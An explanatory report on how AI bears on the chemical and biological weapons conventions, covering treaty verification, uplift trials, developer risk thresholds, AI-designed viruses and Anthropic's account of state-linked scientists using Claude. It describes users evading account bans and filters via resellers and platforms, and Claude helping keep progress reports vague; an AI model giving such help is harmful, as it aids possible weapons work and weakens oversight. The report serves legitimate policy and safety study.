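# AI and the bans on chemical and biological weapons: government concern, expert input and verification

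## What do the bans on chemical and biological weapons cover, and who enforces them?

Two treaties outlaw chemical and biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring weapons made from disease-causing organisms or from toxins, the poisons that living things make. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans weapons that work by poisoning. Nearly every country has joined both. Negotiators finished both texts long before AI could help design molecules, proteins or experiments as well as it can today, and governments have begun to ask what difference that makes. In November 2026, Britain told the CWC's members that AI offers opportunities for peaceful chemistry and for checking compliance, but could also change "the nature and prevalence of the threat we face" (Department for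 Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare" in war, but it left states free to develop, make and store the weapons. The two later treaties closed this gap, which *The INTENT Framework*, a policy paper on the BWC by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, counts as the protocol's main weakness.

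### Weapons defined by purpose

The drafters could have written a list of forbidden substances. In both treaties they defined a weapon mainly by what somebody wants it for.

Article I of the BWC, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs reproduces in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", if their types and quantities have no justification for protective, medical or other peaceful purposes. It also covers equipment and means of delivery designed to use them in conflict or for other hostile ends. Article II of the CWC, in the text that the OPCW publishes (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out that treaty), works the other way round. Every toxic chemical, and every precursor that goes into making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends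 it for a permitted purpose. There are four of those:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. It also requires the types and quantities to fit the purpose. A firm may legally keep a toxic precursor for its plastics line, but it breaks the law if it keeps far more than the line could ever use, even if it states a peaceful purpose.

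The same substance can be lawful in one setting and a weapon in another. Chlorine is on none of the CWC's lists and industry uses it worldwide, but attackers have used it as a chemical weapon in recent years. Police may fire tear gas at a riot, but the CWC forbids armies to use riot control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare. In its November statement, Britain accused Russia of doing this in Ukraine.

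If an AI model proposes a previously unknown poison or pathogen and somebody makes it for hostile use, the treaties already ban it and need no amendment. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings for many years, explains in a background note in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the criterion extends the prohibitions to pathogens and toxins not yet discovered. Bijl and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI-designed pathogens, automated laboratories and language models that make weapons work easier, since in each case the weapon would still be a biological agent meant for hostile use. Daniel Feakes, who heads the BWC's small support office, told Vox in 2023 that the broad wording makes the convention "quite future-proof".

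The same article made a common mistake in calling the CWC narrower because it bans specific agents. The ban covers more than the listed chemicals, and Article II states that the lists exist for applying verification measures. This matters here because a treaty that banned only named chemicals would not cover new ones.

The criterion makes violations hard to prove, because intent leaves few traces. A laboratory that studies a dangerous virus to make a vaccine can look much like one that studies it to make a weapon. The broad wording also lets states disagree about what the convention covers. In 1996, as Bijl and colleagues recount, Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, and at the BWC meetings that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands said the convention does not cover insects. Guthrie adds that diplomats rarely mention the criterion directly, even though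 the whole treaty rests on it.

### The chemical treaty's inspectors

The CWC set up the OPCW, based in The Hague, to run the treaty. The OPCW works from three lists of chemicals, called schedules. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for student conferences, summarises Schedule 1 as covering toxic chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and that states developed or used primarily as weapons. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more ordinary commercial uses.

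Four kinds of control follow, which the organisation sets out in OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*:

- **Declarations.** States parties report on the listed chemicals that their industries make, process or consume.
- **Routine inspections.** Inspectors visit the declared plants to confirm that the declarations are complete and accurate. These are cooperative visits. The inspectors check paperwork against the plant and do not conduct an investigation.
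- **Transfer rules.** States parties may trade Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals only with one another. Schedule 3 chemicals may go to an outsider only if the recipient certifies the end use and promises not to pass them on.
- **Challenge inspections.** Any state party can ask for an inspection anywhere on another's territory, at very short notice and at declared or undeclared sites. The other state may not refuse.

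The OPCW also investigates alleged use of chemical weapons, and a network of designated laboratories analyses the samples. Each state party must make it a crime for people and companies to do anything the treaty forbids states to do.

The CWC's ban covers a chemical that an AI model has only just proposed, but the treaty's schedules don't list it. States would therefore not have to declare it as a scheduled chemical, and routine inspectors would have no entry to compare a sample with. A challenge inspection could still cover it, but only if a government were suspicious enough to request one. The CWC thus bans more chemicals than its routine checks cover, and AI mostly affects those checks.

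Stockpile destruction is the organisation's most visible achievement. According to the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross), states parties had to destroy any chemical weapons and production plants they owned, in principle within ten years of the treaty's entry into force. Britain credits the CWC with helping to rid the world of entire declared stockpiles. The word "declared" matters because the Assad government in Syria left remnants of its programme behind. In October 2026, the *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from the FCDO (Britain's foreign ministry), welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions there only that August.

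In its budget decision for 2026–2027, the OPCW (2025) set spending at €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and provisionally at €82.0 million for 2027. The budget provides for 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. The OPCW also called on 32 states parties to pay overdue contributions.

The CWC has 193 states parties, according to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, a report by the Russian state agency TASS on the annual conference of November 2026, where changes to the 2027 budget were on the agenda. The Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior has led the OPCW since July. Member states elect its 41-seat governing body, the Executive Council. Russia failed to win a seat for the fourth time in a row, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Росія вчетверте поспіль не отримала місце у Виконавчій раді*,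 which published the figures with the Ukrainian foreign minister's announcement.

### The biological treaty's articles

The BWC is a much barer construction: fifteen short articles and no inspectorate. Seven of them matter for the arguments about AI. In UNODA's summary they amount to this:

- **Article I** is the prohibition itself.
- **Article III** forbids states parties to transfer biological weapons, or to assist, encourage or induce "anyone" to make or acquire them.
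- **Article IV** obliges each state to take whatever national measures it needs to prohibit and prevent such weapons on its territory and under its control.
- **Article V** commits states to consult one another and to cooperate in solving problems.
- **Article VI** lets a state ask the UN Security Council to investigate an alleged breach, and obliges states parties to cooperate if the Council does so.
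- **Article VII** promises help to any state party that a violation has put in danger.
- **Article X** promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes.

Articles III and X are in tension. A state that refuses to export laboratory equipment will cite Article III to justify the refusal, and the would-be buyer will cite Article X to contest it.

In practice, a government that suspects another of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention can hold talks under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022, Russia took allegations about American-backed biological weapons work in Ukraine to the Council. Other countries rejected the allegations and accused Russia of using the treaty to spread disinformation, and there was no inspectorate to investigate.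 States had tried during the 1990s to negotiate a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001.

The BWC has confidence-building measures (CBMs) instead of inspections. These are yearly reports in which states parties describe activities and facilities such as their biodefence work and laboratories. Feakes explained the system to delegates in August 2025 (United Nations, 2025, machine transcript). States parties agreed on the reports in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", worked out the forms in 1987 and expanded them in 1991. They last changed the forms in 2011, in minor ways. The six current forms cover the previous calendar year and are due by 15 April.

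Participation is rising. CBW Events (2025) counted 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024, the latter from roughly three in five members and the highest number as of Feakes's talk. The number of states that had never sent a report fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 by August 2025. But around 65% of the reports received by then in 2025 were open only to other states parties, and it is not clear that those states read them. When Feakes's office polled about 60 national officials at a workshop in late 2024, 29% said they never looked at other countries' reports and only 7% said they did so regularly. Feakes said that the reports are not equivalent to CWC declarations, do not replace verification and were not designed for judging compliance.

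His office, the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), collects the reports, helps states fill them in and supports their meetings. It has no power to inspect. UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five ISU officers and one intern as the meeting's secretariat. The ISU used voluntary contributions to build and later rebuild the website for the yearly reports, which suggests how small it is compared with an organisation that has €83 million a year.

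The BWC has shortcomings, but its membership is broad. Comoros and Kiribati became its 188th and 189th states parties in 2025, as CBW Events (2025) recorded, and La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) still gave the total as 189 in April 2026. Egypt and Syria have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Israel has done neither. The members review the treaty about every five years and make decisions by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Since 2023 a Working Group has been negotiating ways to strengthen the treaty, also by consensus.

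How much the lack of inspectors has weakened the BWC is debatable. Guthrie concedes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that people often call the convention weak, and for good reason, but he also gives it a major part of the credit for biological weapons not spreading as widely as many had feared. His claim is plausible but very hard to test. The Soviet Union joined the BWC and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years, the extent of which became clear only after the country collapsed in 1991. Without inspectors, members have no way under the treaty to find out how many such cases there are.

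### Where the two regimes meet

Toxins fall under the BWC because they come from living things, and under the CWC, "regardless of their origin", because they harm by chemical action. The OPCW's work therefore extends partly into biology, and in October 2026 Britain backed a draft decision to give it a network of laboratories for analysing biological toxins. On the same reading, a toxin designed with AI would fall within the remit of the CWC's inspectors, but a designed virus would not.

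The UN Secretary-General also has a mechanism, outside both treaties, for investigating the alleged use of either kind of weapon. The General Assembly approved its procedures in 1990, and nobody has updated the core of them since, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports that in October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked for a review of those procedures. Because the mechanism deals with alleged use, it offers little help to a state that suspects a weapons programme which has not yet harmed anyone.

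### Three kinds of AI system

Discussions of AI and these weapons often conflate language models, biological design tools and automated laboratories, which do different things. A language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from enormous amounts of text and produces text in reply. It can explain published science, help plan a project or suggest why an experiment failed. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as the sequences and structures of proteins, and predicts or proposes new proteins, genes or other structures. Chemists have similar tools for molecules. The Working Group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened its August 2026 session by pointing to recent reports of AI-designed viruses unknown in nature. An automated laboratory uses software-controlled machines to carry out experiments with little manual work. Researchers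 can connect the three, with a language model passing requests to a design tool and sending the results to a laboratory.

A weapons effort needs information, materials, practical skill and organisation. The information covers what to make, how to make it and what to do when it goes wrong. The materials are ingredients, equipment and somewhere to work, while the practical skill is the kind people learn more at the bench than from reading. Organisation means money, staff, time and the ability to keep a secret. Language models and design tools provide information. A design tool produces a file, and somebody still has to make the substance and test whether it behaves as predicted. Automated laboratories are the exception because they can do some of the handwork, but they still need supplies and an operator who lets the job run.

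The treaties focus heavily on physical items. Nonproliferation eLearning, a European teaching course, divides a chemical weapon into the toxic agent, the means of delivery and specialised equipment, and notes that the CWC treats each as a weapon even on its own. All three are physical objects, as are the things inspectors count, but a design on a hard disk is not. On a plain reading, such a design can still be part of a crime, because both treaties ban development as well as possession and Article III of the BWC bans helping "anyone" to acquire a biological weapon. Enforcing those bans, however, requires showing what the design was for. Neither treaty binds AI companies directly. Article IV of the BWC and the CWC's requirement to criminalise banned activities place the duty on the state where a company works, and that state decides what, if anything, to ask of the people who build the models.

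## What has AI been shown to add to the danger?

How much a government should ask of AI companies depends on how much their models would help someone who wants a weapon. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with the other means available. Anthropic, which makes Claude, argues that there is reason to expect some uplift because a sufficiently advanced model, unlike a website, might help in real time when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong.

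Researchers cannot directly measure how much AI helps people build chemical or biological weapons, because the experiment would require helping volunteers build such a weapon. Instead, they study molecules designed on a computer but never made, harmless laboratory work, answers to difficult test questions, and records of what customers asked a chatbot to do. Each method covers only part of what a weapons effort needs.

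### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

The best-known exercise comes from chemistry. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, hosts a regular conference on new science that could matter to the two treaties. Switzerland started the series in 2014 with a particular interest in the overlap between chemistry and biology, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. For one of these meetings, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in Raleigh, North Carolina, had to prepare a talk on how someone might misuse software like its own.

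The software proposes new molecules and normally steers away from toxic ones, but the company's scientists made it favour them. The run took under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). Suuberg's *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (2022) puts the yield at about 40,000 candidates. Fabio Urbina of the company told Scientific American, in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, that the work felt "a little surreal" because it hardly differed from designing drugs.

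The scientists made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as poisonous as the software predicted, or whether a chemist could make them. Their three-page commentary, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, describes a thought experiment that became "a computational proof". That proof shows only that people who already have the software, the data and the training can get a long list of suspected poisons in an afternoon.

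A list of poisons is far from a weapon, because a poison has to be made and must also be stable enough to store and spread. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called AI-invented chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough agents. The remark has some merit, since an attacker who can choose from known poisons gains little killing power from a new one. But a new chemical could still appeal to an attacker because it would be missing from the CWC's schedules. The OPCW has since taken up the misuse of such AI tools.

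### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners do laboratory work. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but with all known chatbots blocked.

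The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a harmless virus from gene therapy. They received safety training but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used a chatbot.

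The main measure Hong and colleagues registered in advance was how many people would finish the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models and five without them finished all three. The researchers and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had expected far more people to finish.

| Share finishing the core sequence | Internet only | With language models |
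|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption before the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Panel's forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Nine successes are too few for the last row to prove that chatbots don't help. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few completions had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely to succeed) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely). Because that range includes no effect, the estimate doesn't establish uplift, but it does make a tenfold effect very unlikely, at least for those models and those people. For the core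 sequence, the same analysis gave 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, that interval would mean that somewhere between one novice in 22 and one in six would finish.

The participants with chatbots also did better on measures that the main result leaves out. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Somebody with more than eight weeks might turn this kind of lead into a finished product, but we can't tell from the trial.

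One explanation for why the chatbots did not help more is that the work required tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up by watching and doing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which is consistent with this. But the models were also often wrong. They frequently proposed incorrect DNA sequences and reagents in the assembly task, and Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", as Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think-tank RAND later reviewed the participants' transcripts. They also found frequent bad advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, according to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

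The distinction affects how long the result will stay valid. A more accurate chatbot would fix bad advice but do little for a person with clumsy hands. The trial used mid-2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. Developers have since released much stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

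Other features of the design could make the results overstate or understate the danger. The participants had a free laboratory and a stocked inventory, which a real attacker would have to arrange, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so they answered more requests than the public versions would. But the participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the two funders. Each funder had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

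### Much larger gains on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, reports what looks like the opposite result. Novices answered difficult biology questions or did computing tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat the experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores.

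The study was small, with ten people from outside the sciences and 47 with technical backgrounds, and it involved no laboratory work. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may make the novices look better by comparison. Still, the interval is so far above one that chance is unlikely to explain the result, and language models clearly help beginners with the information part of the work.

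The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to identify what has probably gone wrong in an experiment. According to the Hindustan Times, virologists averaged 22% on it and novices with language models 28%, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that the best model score in April 2025 was 43.8%. A person who asks a model poor questions, or overrules a right answer, gets only part of the benefit. People may well get better at using models, and uplift would then grow even if the models did not improve.

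Zhang's and Hong's results are compatible, because a novice can find out much more with a chatbot and still fail at the laboratory work. Test scores therefore don't measure how close somebody is to making a weapon, though companies publish many more of them than laboratory trials.

### What the developers have concluded

In July 2025, while Hong's participants were at work, OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" for biology. This seems to contradict the participants' results, because "High" is the level at which OpenAI thinks a model could give novices meaningful help towards known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic has two thresholds, one for non-novel chemical and biological weapons and one for novel ones. In its 2026 system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, Anthropic treats the first threshold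 as reached but not the second.

The companies adopted these assumptions as a precaution. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background, according to Hindustan Times. Ruling out such help takes far more evidence than failing to find it. A trial that would probably miss a doubling of the odds isn't enough for a company that aims to rule out serious help, so OpenAI could accept every number in Hong's paper and still keep its classification.

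The companies wrote these thresholds themselves, run or commission most of the tests, and decide whether a model has crossed the line. Outside specialists and government institutes also test some of the models, but they don't certify the companies' decisions. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably generate protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, which gives the companies' caution some independent support.

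In September 2026, Anthropic said in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* that its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company said that the evidence is no longer certain for its current models and that it cannot give the same assurance about them.

Some developers' evidence is much thinner. Before releasing its model Beam, the company Reflection had a small group of novices write plans for recreating a virus that could serve as a weapon, some with Beam and some with a rival model, Kimi K3. The exercise involved no laboratory work, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the study is not statistically significant. By comparing Beam with another AI model instead of the internet, Reflection tested whether its release would add to a risk that already exists. If every developer makes the same comparison,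 each new model can look harmless next to the last one while the total risk rises.

### Designed toxins and designed viruses

Biological design tools have had less testing with human users, so the best overview is an expert review, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). In it, a committee examined what such tools could add to three kinds of harm. The National Academies disclose that the US Department of Defense and the Army Research Office helped fund the review.

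The committee found that existing tools can design and redesign toxins, and that some of the results might get past the checks that DNA makers run on their orders. It judged that the harm would probably stay local, since a toxin does not spread from person to person. It was more sceptical that the tools could make existing pathogens more dangerous. They might model a few specific features linked to virulence, but the data are limited and the biology involves many interacting parts. The committee wrote that no available tool could create a virus from scratch and that it knew of no dataset suitable for training such a tool.

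All three findings concern design, and the committee regarded physical production as a major barrier that AI does not necessarily lower. It also recommended that the US government watch for specific warning signs. For example, officials should assess the risk of weapons development if a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus able to copy itself.

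Part of that condition has since come true. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used the AI models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete viral genomes. These models learn from genomes much as a chatbot learns from text. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that sixteen of the designs became working viruses that infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria. The committee's statement about viruses from scratch therefore needs at least a qualification, though it is debatable whether a design counts as "from scratch" when the model has learned from existing genomes.

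These viruses, called bacteriophages, infect bacteria and not people, and doctors hope to use some of them to treat infections. Their genomes are much smaller than those of many viruses that infect humans. The researchers did not show that a model can design a virus to infect humans, spread between them or make them ill, the properties that the committee said the tools could not yet predict. Whether a model can design even bacteriophages "predictably" depends on how many designs failed alongside the sixteen that worked. Even so, a computer can now propose an entire working virus of a simple kind, and states can no longer treat that as speculation.

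The production barrier is also less fixed than when the committee wrote. OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a target protein by 40%, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*. The committee had named automated laboratories as the development that might make designs easier to build and test. But making one protein cheaply in a well-equipped robotic facility is much easier than making a dangerous virus in secret. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there was no public evidence as of October 2026 that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or carried out unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous agent.

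### Working scientists who used Claude

Experiments of this kind can't show whether anyone with a laboratory and state backing wants an AI company's help. In its September report, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. To Anthropic's knowledge, no company had published such evidence before. Headlines saying that Anthropic had blocked the attempts were only partly correct.

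In one case, in May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways related to its spread and ability to evade immunity. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was planned for a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to language models in countries where it does not sell Claude. Many of them were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and Claude later helped edit some of the project's research papers.

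A second researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan and analyse work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited that person to two older, weaker ones, and Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical. The filters interfered much less in the other three cases. A customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, to draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The application was about the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Two more researchers worked on toxins in state-backed programmes, and one of them told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in official progress reports. The filters let most of the toxin work through by design, because Anthropic had built them to stop novices from making known weapons.

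Anthropic does not claim the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of imminent threats. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," said Jacob Klein, a senior security official at the company, in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The BWC permits protective research, including at military institutes. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

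Anthropic's claims are hard for others to judge because it withheld the names of the countries and institutions, partly to protect the scientists. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who once oversaw a review of American biosecurity, read the report before publication and said that it gave real-world support to existing fears. But reading the report would not have let her check the records behind it, and neither she nor Anthropic could know what the laboratories intended. Anthropic also concludes that companies should offer the most advanced biological help only to users they have vetted, which concerns its own business. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, argued for much the same thing, according to Khaama Press' *Anthropic Blocks Suspected Attempts to Use AI for Biological Weapons Research*.

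The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a briefing for the US Congress, cites the report and repeats the caveat about intent. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* is less careful. It reports the company as saying that the five cases "provide evidence of capability", but Anthropic wrote those words about laboratory-style evaluations of its models.

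### Novices, skilled groups and state programmes

The biosecurity researcher David Manheim says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing." Much of the disagreement about the evidence arises because people have different attackers in mind.

For **novices**, the open question is whether they can do the laboratory work. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on the difficulty of this work and create a false sense of security. Their example, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build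 a bomb, shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work. But making explosives is different from making viruses, and most of Hong's participants failed even with a stocked laboratory. The risk also depends on intent. Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do seldom have the skills. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert estimates to turn capability test results into estimates of risk, and acknowledges much debate among experts, over lone attackers in particular.

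**Skilled groups**, such as a few trained biologists or chemists without government backing, are the case with the least direct evidence, since Hong and Zhang tested novices. Yet there are reasons to expect AI to give skilled groups more uplift. Hong and colleagues note that people with expertise can spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question, which their own participants struggled to do. The chemists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals needed only hours because they knew their tools. A trained group that lacks one speciality might gain the most, because a model could fill that gap. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that would settle this, and running one would raise safety problems.

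**State programmes** already have laboratories, materials, staff and money, so they need a chatbot's basic advice least. AI instead offers them speed and a wider choice of designs. This is consistent with Anthropic's cases, in which the help ranged from editing and data analysis to drafting a full research plan. The cases are not evidence of a weapons programme, but they suggest that state-supported scientists find these models useful enough to go to some trouble for access. AI may also make a programme easier to keep secret, because replacing some scientists with software would leave fewer people who could reveal it. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom did not know its purpose, and one of its leaders, Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992.

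## What have governments, armed forces and intelligence services said about the risk?

Some of the earliest official attention to AI and these weapons came from scientists who work on protecting people from such weapons. Spiez Laboratory, which invited the company that generated the 40,000 molecules to speak, is part of the civil protection office in Switzerland's defence ministry. Its conference series on new science, Spiez CONVERGENCE, began in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT was released. Presidents and intelligence chiefs took up the subject later, and they have mostly issued warnings without publishing much of the evidence behind them.

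### Why a Swiss laboratory took the lead

A laboratory that has to detect poisons needs to know what chemists might make next. Spiez also has a direct stake in the CWC, because it analyses samples for the OPCW. It was one of the seven laboratories that formed the OPCW's network in 1998, the organisation's head said in a speech at the 2022 conference (OPCW, 2022). Spiez adds chemical data to the OPCW's reference library and trains analysts from other laboratories. Its arms control page also lists its support for the UN Secretary-General's investigations of alleged use.

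The CWC provides for a Scientific Advisory Board at the OPCW, and the Spiez conferences grew out of that board's discussions. BWC members had never agreed on a similar body, so keeping up with the science depended on individual governments taking the initiative, as the Swiss organisers explained in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. Switzerland took on the area where chemistry and biology overlap. Chemists make the DNA that biologists put into cells, for example, and factories use enzymes to make chemicals. Someone who follows only one of the treaties could easily miss why such changes matter.

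Swiss universities were not pressing for this work. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a project with scientists from more than 30 Swiss academic institutes, only one of which reportedly had specific guidelines for responsible behaviour. Most participants thought the misuse of biological material was a very low risk compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They may have been right, but that view made them unlikely to organise conferences on the subject.

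Spiez Laboratory runs the series with the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, a technical university, and with support from the foreign and defence ministries. The organisers look for research that could affect the treaties and invite the people doing it, who come from start-ups, universities and multinational companies. Government officials who work on the bans also attend. Speakers are asked "What harm could your research do?", and many start thinking about it before they arrive.

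The topics have changed as the science has advanced. The organisers reviewed gene editing in 2018 and presented the subject to diplomats at a CWC Review Conference that November, according to *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2018* (Mogl and Schmidt, 2018). By 2022 the programme included automated chemical synthesis and deep learning, the technique behind most current AI.

The organisers also revisited a fear from when 3D printing was new, that weapon makers would use it to print equipment and so get around export controls. By 2022 the technology had not developed as people had feared. The organisers called the exercise in designing molecules with AI a wake-up call, but pointed out that an attacker would find established agents easier to make.

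*Spiez CONVERGENCE 2016* (Schmidt and Mogl) states that Spiez Laboratory alone is responsible for the conference reports, which are not an official Swiss position. Scientists can therefore discuss an uncertain danger without committing their government to a view of it. A diplomat who cites a Spiez report is citing expert opinion and cannot claim Switzerland's backing.

### The United States: from a presidential order to an intelligence assessment

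President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required the Department of Homeland Security to assess which AI models might increase chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and to recommend what to do about them. The department also had to consider how AI could reduce those risks. It worked with the Department of Energy and the White House science office.

The job went to the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. Its head, Mary Ellen Callahan (2024), gave Congress a preview that March in *Securing our Nation from WMDs*. She expected AI tools to "lower the barrier for all actors across the sophistication spectrum" who wanted to plan and carry out such attacks. She said publicly available models already helped researchers think up new biological and chemical agents, design experiments and troubleshoot their procedures. The remedy she proposed was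 mainly cooperation between government and industry, with voluntary codes of conduct for companies.

Callahan's office finished the 24-page report in late April 2024 and released it on 21 June, according to MeriTalk. The office still regarded access to a laboratory as a hurdle, but it was concerned about cloud laboratories, automated facilities that customers use remotely. These might let somebody develop parts of a weapon without attracting attention, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). The recommendations built on voluntary promises that AI companies had already made to the White House, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Callahan told GZERO in an interview that the aim was to balance containing risk with encouraging innovation.

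That report is now mainly of historical interest because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In March, on the BWC's fiftieth anniversary, Secretary of State Marco Rubio restated America's commitment to the treaty without mentioning AI (*Commemorating The 50th Anniversary Of The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2025). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, however, the administration warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens, and proposed stricter screening of DNA orders and government testing of the most advanced models.

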